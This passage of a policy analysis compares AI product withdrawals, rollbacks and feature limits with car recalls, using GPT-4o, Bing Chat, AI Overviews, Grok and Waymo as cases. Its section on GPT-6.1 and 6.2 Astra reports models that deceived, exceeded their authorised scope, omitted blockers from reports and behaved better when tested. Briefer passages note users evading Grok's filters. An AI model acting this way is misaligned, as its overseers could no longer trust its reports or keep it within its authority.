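- a trigger for withdrawal that the company had written down before launch;
- withdrawals over faults that the public had not noticed;
- cases where people complained loudly and the company kept the feature, because its tests found no danger;
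- test results showing that the repaired version no longer had the fault.

Medical trials use triggers set in advance. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson both paused trials of their COVID-19 vaccines when a participant fell ill. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the researcher running a trial must report the illness to the company, which must tell the regulator and a board of independent advisers. The trial stops if the company or the board is worried. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. Such a pause is clearly not a reaction to headlines, because the rules required the report before there were any.

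Of the five kinds of evidence, unprompted withdrawals may be the most informative. Suppose a developer with good safeguards would withdraw 90% of dangerously faulty products after an outcry and 50% without one, while a developer that cares only about publicity would withdraw 80% and 5%. (These numbers are also invented.) A withdrawal after an outcry is then only 1.1 times as likely to come from the first developer, which is almost no evidence of good safeguards, but a withdrawal without an outcry is ten times as likely to. Meta, Google and OpenAI all acted after an outcry, so their withdrawals are weak evidence about their safeguards. A company would have to publish its unprompted withdrawals to get credit for them.

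### A fault stopped before release

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a faulty model before releasing it. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The case shows an alternative to withdrawal, since the public never had access to the model.

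Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The scope result reversed a recent gain, since OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better at staying within its scope than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

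These faults matter more as people supervise models less. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model's expected strength was handling tasks without human help. A user who hands over a long task depends on the model's own report to learn what it did.

The decision had some downside for OpenAI. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that it became public a day before the company's annual developer conference. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell.

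After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case is good public evidence that this has happened at least once. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted by the Science Media Centre, welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli thought it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

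The next model only partly solved the problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress in keeping the model within its authorisation. But it was less honest about its own work in two tests, where it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked it, such as a missing file. The system card has a section on this fault, under the name "blocker deception".

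OpenAI released the model anyway and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. These instructions resemble the prompt edit of April 2025 and presumably do not help customers who use the model outside Codex. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. That warning is more pressing for GPT-6.2 Astra because the model is more aware of being tested, so its better behaviour in simulated workplaces may not carry over to real ones.

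Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra still spared the public any exposure to it, which no rollback can do. Checking models this way also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 system card, describes reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing its launches.

### When a developer cannot take a model back

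A withdrawal works only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable" for such models. Meta could close the Galactica demo in a morning, but it could not delete the copies of the model on other people's computers. An attacker who steals a model's weights, or builds a close copy by studying its outputs, can also keep using that copy after the developer shuts down the original.

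Freely available weights can also undermine another company's safeguards. In a third scenario, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters on a stronger one, which then gives instructions for making airborne rabies. The stronger model's developer still fully controls it but has to withdraw it from everyone, including trusted customers, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

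Cloud companies could help to identify a harmful AI service and switch it off, because most large-scale AI services run in their data centres, whoever made the model. They could do little about someone running a small model on a private machine. O'Brien and colleagues would rather developers kept control of their models from the start and looked for other ways to give researchers the benefits of open release.

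Customers who depend on a model are the other obstacle. Shutting down a model may break software that a business has built on it and send the business to a competitor. In some industries, the interruption could cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues expect resistance to grow as more people use AI for more sensitive work. They suggest that developers write the right to withdraw a model into their contracts, require critical customers to keep a backup, and offer refunds or credits. Guarantees of uninterrupted service should have exceptions for emergencies, so that a contract never pushes a company to restore a dangerous model.

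None of the well-known withdrawals tested whether a company would withdraw a model that thousands of businesses used every day. In each case, the company had little to lose. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that produced toxic posts, after 16 hours in 2016, and Galactica lasted only a little longer, so few customers can have come to rely on either. The April update to GPT-4o was in general use for only days and was never available to outside developers. People who used Gemini to make pictures of people could use other image generators instead.

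### Would calling withdrawals failures discourage them?

Supporters of the intervention view also argue that if databases record withdrawals as failures, a company may leave a faulty model running to avoid having a failure recorded, as a carmaker may put off a recall until a regulator forces one.

Wei and Heim provide some support for this. They distinguish two goals of incident reporting: learning how to prevent future failures and holding someone accountable for past ones. One system could in theory serve both, but they found that such systems are rare because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that could fine it for them. They also describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

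They propose building separate systems. For AI withdrawals, a confidential system could collect technical accounts of what happened, including warnings that staff gave before launch. A second system could take complaints from the public and pass evidence of harm to a regulator with the power to investigate.

The argument is weaker for today's public databases. The AI Incident Database cannot fine anyone, and by the time its editors record a case, press coverage has usually already damaged the company's reputation. A company that leaves a fault in place also risks an entry for that fault. A label discourages withdrawal only if withdrawing makes an entry more likely or more severe, as happened when the OECD's monitor treated Gemini's suspension as proof of harm. Editors can avoid this by applying the same test to a fault whether or not the company withdrew the product.

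Accountability can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. An AI database that excused prompt withdrawals would create a similar loophole, and companies would have reason to interpret "prompt" loosely.

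Counting withdrawals as successes would create a worse incentive than counting them as failures. A developer that released ten faulty models and withdrew them all would have ten successes, while one that caught the same faults in testing would have none, because databases of withdrawals do not record launches that never happened.

Editors could avoid both problems by scoring prevention and response separately. GPT-4o's entry would show a poor launch decision and a fast rollback. Galactica's entry would show a launch without proper checks and a quick takedown that left the weights in circulation. Withdrawing a faulty model quickly would improve a company's record, though less than not releasing it at all.

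## The view that withdrawals are recalls of defective products

The record of a car recall describes a defect and its remedy. The law does not require an injury before a recall, and no one has to judge the recall a failure or a success in order to record it. An AI database could treat withdrawals the same way. For the GPT-4o rollback, its editors would record that the April 2025 update flattered users to a dangerous degree and that OpenAI replaced it within days. They would not need to identify anyone who was harmed, or decide whether OpenAI deserved more blame for the launch than credit for the reversal.

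Companies that make automated driving systems already file recalls for software changes, which makes it more plausible to view AI withdrawals as recalls of defective products.

### How a US car recall works

In the United States, a carmaker must recall vehicles that don't meet a federal safety standard or have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016), explained in guidance on automated driving how it decides whether there is a defect and whether the risk is unreasonable.

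A defect can be established from a product's failure record or by identifying the cause of a hazard. Under the first method, a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times, meaning more than a trivial number, in normal use, which includes misuse and neglect that the maker could reasonably foresee. NHTSA also considers how often comparable parts fail, how much the part matters to safety and how severe the consequences are. Under the second, if engineers know what creates a hazard in software, the software is defective even if it has never failed on the road.

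NHTSA usually judges the risk by asking whether the defect is likely to lead to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For a very dangerous fault, such as one that can start an engine fire, a court has accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be too many.

The procedure comes mainly from the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* and NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020):

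1. The manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. If it does not, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue its case.
2. Within five working days of the decision, the manufacturer sends NHTSA a report that identifies the affected vehicles and describes the defect and the danger. It must also supply the number of vehicles, the share likely to have the defect, the planned remedy and a dated history of the evidence, but some of this can follow later.
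3. The manufacturer notifies owners and dealers and provides a remedy without charge. Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, this can be a repair, a replacement vehicle or a refund.
4. The manufacturer reports on its progress every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

Tesla's largest recall of 2023 went through all four steps. It concerned Autosteer, a feature that helps with steering while the driver stays responsible for the car. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 into 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. NHTSA widened the investigation the next year. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reported that the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which drivers had allegedly been using Tesla's Autopilot system and focused on 322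 of them.

Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December 2023 and filed its report five working days later, on 12 December. The defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. All 2,031,220 affected vehicles were to get a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver's attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 90% of the vehicles by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, leaving about 24,000 unfixed.

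Tesla wrote in its report that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the vehicles to resolve the investigation. A company can therefore formally report a defect and a remedy while disputing that it did anything wrong.

### Recalls of driving software

| Recall | Defect | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2023 | Could speed or cross junctions unpredictably | 362,758 | 18 warranty claims | Software update |
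| Tesla, December 2023 | Weak controls against driver misuse | 2,031,220 | 322 crashes that NHTSA focused on | Software update |
| Cruise, November 2023 | Could pull over after a collision when it should stay still | 950 | One pedestrian dragged | Pause, then software update |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Could drive on past a stopped school bus | 2,895 in a later review | No collisions reported | Software update |
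| Waymo, spring 2026 | Could drive into standing water | 3,791 | One empty car at a flooded road | Operating limits, with a final fix to follow |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Could enter freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries described | Limits, then software update |
| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | Could enter closed freeway lanes; could ignore police hand signals | 4,488 | 11 lane entries, no collisions | No freeway driving; update for hand signals |

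The Tesla recalls concern features that assist a human driver, while Cruise and Waymo run robotaxis without a driver. According to Fortune (2023), the faulty software in Tesla's February recall was Full Self-Driving Beta, which also needed a driver's supervision despite its name.

Cruise's recall followed a serious injury. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how the robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, then misread the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian along. Cruise stopped its driverless service on 26 October and filed a recall of all its driverless cars on 7 November. It did so even though it estimated that a similar collision might recur at most about once in 10 million miles of driving, as Fox Business'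 *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported.

Waymo's recalls are a better test of the claim that a recall does not require prior harm. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. The report mentions no collision in any of the 13 cases. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

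That remedy did not last. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo filed two more recalls days after the ban, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One was for a fault with police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed, and the other was for the fault with closed lanes, which it was still working on. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes an earlier press figure of 3,871, which matches the June recall and may have come from it.

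An injury can also occur without a recall. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, because a collision alone does not establish that the car was defective. An incident database would put the child's injury first and might list the closed lanes only as a hazard.

A recall can also come after the repair. Cruise had finished updating 300 vehicles by 25 March 2023, according to NHTSA, but still filed a recall on 4 April because the old software could misjudge how buses and articulated lorries would move. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed that May, covers software older than a release from the previous November. Under this practice, completing its rollback first would not have exempted OpenAI from filing.

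### The dispute over the word "recall"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objects to calling a software update a recall. In 2022, he called the term "outdated & inaccurate" for what he described as a tiny update sent over the internet, and said Tesla knew of no injuries (Fortune, 2022). Five months later, he called the term "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, made a similar case in a petition. According to Teslarati's *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’*, he wanted NHTSA to stop calling over-the-air updates "recalls" and to stop requiring paper notices. Tesla had recently recalled about 2.2 million vehicles to enlarge the lettering on some warning lights, and the letters to owners went out roughly two months later.

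NHTSA replied that a recall notice acknowledges a safety defect or a breach of a safety rule, "regardless of the manner of the repair". Owners need to know about the problem in case the update fails to download or does not fix it. The agency had already applied this principle to Tesla in 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Tesla had sent out an Autopilot update that helped cars recognise parked emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. NHTSA told the company that an update that reduces an unreasonable safety risk requires a recall.

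In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Smith (2024) sides with the regulator. He points out that an easy repair does not make the original danger less serious, and that many updates are not recalls because they improve a product that was already reasonably safe. He prefers to distinguish "physical" from "virtual" recalls, since a virtual recall rarely inconveniences the owner and can reach almost every vehicle.

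The critics are right about the paper letters, and Smith partly agrees. They also have a point about headlines, because "recall" is used for both small lettering and a car that drags a pedestrian. Car recalls, unlike medical device recalls, are not graded by severity. But NHTSA has the better argument about the word itself, as Waymo's school bus recall shows.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Every affected car had received new software before Waymo filed the report. But according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

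OpenAI's rollback had the same weakness. It reached all ChatGPT users within about a day, but the restored version was also sycophantic, and no regulator was checking whether the remedy worked. If the flattery had been a safety defect in a car, NHTSA's rule would also have applied to OpenAI's prompt edit on the Sunday night, because the rule covers attempts to correct a fault even when nothing is withdrawn.

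### Recall and withdrawal in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" more narrowly than most people use them. A withdrawal is a measure to stop an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is a measure to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. By these definitions, the GPT-4o rollback looks more like a recall, because OpenAI disabled a version that was already in use. The fit is imperfect because the Act's term "deployer" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It covers a company that uses ChatGPT for customer service, but not someone at home who asks it about their medication.

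Article 20 of the EU AI Act contains the duty closest to a car recall, and it applies even if no one has been injured. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the businesses that distribute and use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

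The European Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules would delay this duty from August 2026 to as late as 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to as late as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

General chatbots are not normally high-risk systems, so Article 20 would not have covered any of the three withdrawals. Other articles cover the general-purpose models behind these chatbots, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents to include possible corrective measures. A rollback could appear in such a report, but only if a serious incident had already happened.

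None of these laws would require a developer to file an ordinary chatbot rollback as a recall. California's and New York's AI laws cover critical safety incidents, and NHTSA's rules cover only vehicles and their equipment. If a carmaker built GPT-4o into a dashboard, NHTSA could apply its rules to the model, because it counts software as vehicle equipment. Even then, the carmaker would have to file a recall only if the model's flattery made the car more dangerous.

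### What would count as a defect in a chatbot

Car recalls work partly because a car has a specified function, comes in countable units and must meet a legal standard. A general chatbot has only rough equivalents of these.

Tesla could specify in its recall report that Autosteer was meant for controlled-access highways. Nobody can specify ChatGPT's purpose so precisely, because people use it for recipes, computer code and medical questions. The best substitute is a developer's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic April update, so the update was faulty by OpenAI's own standard. This is good evidence of a defect, because OpenAI wrote the rule before the dispute over the update began.

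But a developer can change its rules at any time, and a developer that publishes none cannot break them. If only breaches of these rules counted as defects, the developers with the vaguest rules would have the fewest defects. Advertising can provide some of the missing standards, as when LeCun promised that Galactica would supply "relevant references".

A maker that specifies what its product is for must still consider how people might misuse it. LeCun defended Galactica by comparing it to a driving assistant. A year later, Tesla recalled two million cars because its driving assistant might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Under NHTSA's approach, Galactica's warnings about invented facts would not have settled whether it was defective, since it was easy to foresee that some users would ignore them.

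Counting units is harder. Cruise used its release records to identify 950 copies of the faulty software, one for each robotaxi. OpenAI could count the copies of GPT-4o on its computers, but each copy serves many people, so that count would not measure how many people the fault reached. A useful filing would give the number of users and the length of time. Progress reports would be trivial for a hosted model, which the developer can replace everywhere in a day, but impossible for Galactica, because Meta cannot tell how many downloaded copies people still use.

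The robotaxi recalls also show that a recall rule for chatbots would need to cover products that stay under the maker's control. NHTSA's reporting rules apply to vehicles that have left the maker's direct control, and a model on OpenAI's own computers arguably never does. Cruise and Waymo filed reports even though they owned all the affected cars, but both wrote that they had no owners to notify. OpenAI could give the same reason for not contacting ChatGPT's users. But someone who stopped taking medication with the model's encouragement would need to hear about the fault far more than a Tesla owner whose car had already updated itself.

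No regulator has set a limit for how much a chatbot may flatter its users, but a recall does not always require one. NHTSA can require a recall for a defect whether or not a safety standard exists for the technology. Tesla's Autosteer report, Cruise's November report and Waymo's June report all describe a defect but no violation of a standard.

A regulator could apply similar tests to a chatbot by measuring how often it gives dangerous replies and comparing it with other models. The 2,500 extra dangerous replies among 50 million users in the earlier invented example amount to only one per 20,000 people, but NHTSA does not require failures to affect a large share of products. But a regulator that looked only for unusually bad models would excuse faults common to the whole industry, since many chatbots are sycophantic and all of them sometimes invent facts.

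The regulator would also need to decide which dangers count. The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety in terms of accidents and the deaths or injuries that occur in them. An equivalent definition for chatbots would have to include harm that results from a user's own decisions, and probably psychological harm, or it would miss most of what made the April update dangerous.

Under that wider definition, the GPT-4o update best fits the description of a defective product that needs a recall. It broke a published rule, OpenAI had an early explanation of the cause, and it could foreseeably have caused some users serious harm. Galactica was defective in that it didn't do what Meta had promised, but a two-day demo probably posed little risk of injury. The fault in Gemini's historical images endangered almost nobody. A carmaker with a similar problem could run what Smith calls a "customer satisfaction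 campaign" instead of a recall.

Under car law's terms, the recall view covers only some withdrawals. It also requires that someone outside the company be able to establish the defect. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating Autosteer before Tesla agreed to act. For GPT-4o, the public has only what some OpenAI staff told the press and the company's own account of what went wrong in training.

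## Whether limiting a feature counts as withdrawing it

A developer that finds a serious fault can limit the product instead of withdrawing it entirely, for example by capping how long people use it, blocking certain requests or restricting it to paying customers. Four of the five deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list are limits of this kind, and the fifth is a shutdown. But limits are easy to leave out of a count of withdrawals because the product stays online.

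Leaving out cases where a company only limited a feature would distort the count. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people over a fault that did little concrete harm. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, only limited the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. A list of rollbacks, takedowns and pauses would include Gemini's fault and omit Grok's, which was far worse.

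There are two arguments for omitting limits anyway. A limit leaves the faulty model in service, so it seems closer to OpenAI's prompt edit than to the company's rollback. Developers also adjust their filters constantly, so a list that included every limit would be unusable.

### Bing Chat's cap on conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. According to *Bing Unbound*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other.

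Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. It explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Length matters because Bing sends the model the recent conversation along with each new message, as Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes, so one strange exchange can influence the next reply.

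On 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 turns per day, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and Bing cleared the earlier conversation, as Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained. The session cap directly addressed the trigger Microsoft had identified. The daily cap did much less, since a user could still hold ten five-turn conversations a day.

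Few Bing chat sessions had reached 15 questions. A Microsoft spokesperson told My TechDecisions that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft also wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that its internal tests would not typically have included sessions that long.

The company soon began to relax the cap. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported an increase to six turns per session and 60 per day on 21 February. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), and the session limit had reached eight by 4 March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). On 8 March Microsoft allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) recorded further rises to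 15 and 150, then to 20 and 200 as of 25 March. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

From late March, users could again have conversations as long as those that had caused trouble. By then Microsoft had also worked on the fault itself. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* described a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies. This addressed the first of Microsoft's two explanations. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft, quoted by Digital Trends (2023), credited "steady progress with quality of experience" for the increase on 8 March, but gave no figures. In April Microsoft still listed the cap as its remedy for "conversational drift" and was evaluating others, so it evidently did not think the problem was solved.

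### AI Overviews and the searches that trigger them

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for some searches, with links to web pages. In May 2024 Google made them available to everyone in the United States, and users soon shared absurd examples. One summary suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" as if eating rocks were normal.

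In *AI Overviews*, Google blamed the material the feature had found more than the model's tendency to make things up. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so there was little reliable text to summarise. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website, and the summary repeated it as fact. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in hot cars.

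Google made more than a dozen changes, which fell into two groups. Some limited the use of satire, humour and potentially misleading forum posts in the summaries. Others stopped summaries from appearing for nonsensical questions and for kinds of search where they had not proved helpful. Google also tightened the conditions for showing them on health searches. Only the second group restricted the feature, because users who made those searches no longer got a summary.

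Google wrote that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That rate counts only answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so it leaves out summaries that were wrong but broke no policy. On accuracy, Google wrote only that AI Overviews did about as well as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes web pages.

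The changes did not end the problems. On 12 June 2024, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation" of the feature. In January 2026 Google removed some of its health summaries, although in 2024 it had announced extra protection for health, among other subjects. A developer that blocks a feature for one kind of search at a time may have to keep doing so for years.

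### Grok's image tools

Grok is built into X, Musk's social network. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users could reply to someone's photograph with a single post asking Grok to alter it, and the result would appear in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that anyone making such images previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture and publish it somewhere else.

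The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate includes pictures of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones, because the researchers did not look at users' requests. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Even a small fraction of either figure would mean harm to many people, so this is clearly an incident under all the main definitions.

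xAI and X imposed limits in two steps. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which cut off the vast majority of users, according to Fortune (2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This block covered paying users too. X also stopped Grok on its network from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, as DW reported.

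The limits reduced the number of sexualised images in public posts but did not stop Grok from making them. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown had not consented. According to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters story carried by the Irish Examiner, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the fall could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or very similar requests, so other developers had managed to prevent this fault.

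Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public replies from a later period, 19 February to 27 March. Of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526, or about 3%, in which it had met a request for a sexualised image of a real person. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person shown and may have consented. The 3% cannot be compared with the Center's estimate that 65% of Grok's earlier images were sexualised, because that estimate also counted images that did not show a real person. The confirmed cases do show that the block on the public account was still letting some of these images through more than a month after X announced it.

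The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases of misuse, so suspending them might have prevented more misuse than some of the technical limits did. The paywall was supposed to make abusers easier to identify, since X holds their payment details. But Lefkowitz, whose audit of 43 incidents is cited by Fontana and colleagues, argued that charging for the feature made money from it without dealing with the danger.

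Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's limits on Grok "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open to establish what had gone wrong. In October, Ofcom narrowed the ongoing investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Act does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images. X's block had a similar gap because it applied only to Grok on X.

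The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January, after the limits were in place, because the risks "seem to have materialised" (quoted in Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). The investigation was still open on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect the same week.

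### Exposure, trigger and fault

These limits worked in different ways. The number of bad outputs from a feature is roughly

U × t × f

Here U is the number of times people use the feature, t is the share of uses that meet the conditions for the fault, and f is the chance that the model then produces something bad. A developer can reduce any of the three.

| Limit | Use (U) | Trigger (t) | Fault (f) |
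|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's cap on turns | Shorter sessions for everyone | Almost eliminated, until Microsoft relaxed the cap | Not changed by the cap, but perhaps reduced by tagging |
| Google's blocks on some AI Overviews | Summaries on fewer searches | Reduced for the kinds of search Google had identified | Not changed by the blocks |
| Grok's paywall | Cut sharply | Little direct effect | No change |
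| Grok's block on edits | Little direct effect | Reduced in public posts | Still present in the chatbot |

Cutting use does not necessarily cut harm by the same proportion. Suppose 1,000 people use an image tool and 20 of them abuse it. If a paywall leaves 50 users, 10 of them abusers, use has fallen by 95% but abuse by only half. People who badly want to misuse a tool may be more willing to pay for it than people who were only trying it out.

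Limiting the trigger can be very effective, but only if the developer knows what it is and can detect it. Microsoft's task was easy because software can count five chat turns. Google could block the question about rocks but could not list every other question that only satirists had answered. X had the hardest task. Fontana and colleagues found that users often asked for a series of small edits that could look innocent on their own, and Lefkowitz found that users substituted words to get past the safeguards.

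Removing a feature avoids this difficulty, because it stops even the uses that the developer has not thought of. But it also takes the feature away from everyone with a legitimate use for it. Google accepted that drawback when it paused all of Gemini's images of people, while xAI kept Grok's image tools running despite a much more harmful fault. Whether a developer restricts or removes a feature is therefore a poor guide to how serious the problem was.

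### Does a restriction leave the defect in place?

Limiting a feature usually leaves the underlying fault in place, at least in the model. Grok's replies to the Reuters reporters are good evidence that its safeguards were still weak after both limits. Bing's cap on conversation length did not make the model less confused by long conversations.

A takedown, like a limit on a feature, leaves the defect in place. When Meta closed the Galactica demo, the model still invented references, and anyone could download it. A pause also leaves the model unchanged until the developer repairs or replaces it. Removal is not always permanent. Griffiths (2026) warned in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, that services that block British users or take their sites down can easily become available again. Among the main forms of withdrawal, only a rollback necessarily changes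 the model that people use, and OpenAI's rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic. If an action did not count as a withdrawal because the defect survived, the list would have to exclude Galactica as well as Grok.

The claim also assumes that the product is the model alone. Bing's users were using a chatbot that combined the model with a search engine, standing instructions and, after 17 February, a limit on turns. The limit made that product safer even though the model was the same. Safety regulators in other industries accept this kind of remedy. Waymo's recall over standing water began with limits on where its cars could drive, and American rules on medical devices cover "corrections" as well as "removals".

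### A rule for including restrictions

A restriction belongs on the same list as a rollback if it meets three conditions:

1. It takes away something that users of a released feature could previously do or get.
2. It applies to a whole class of users or requests, not to particular accounts.
3. The developer imposed it because of a fault or misuse, according to its own statement or strong evidence from the timing.

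The first condition separates restrictions from repairs. The second excludes routine moderation, and the third excludes price increases and limits on computing capacity.

| Action | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's cap on turns | Yes | Users lost long conversations because of the model's replies |
| Bing's waiting list | No | Microsoft had it from the start of the preview |
| Google's blocks on some AI Overviews | Yes | Some searches no longer produced a summary |
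| Google's limits on satire and forum posts | No | Users still got summaries, from different sources |
| Grok's paywall and block on edits | Yes | Users lost image tools because of misuse |
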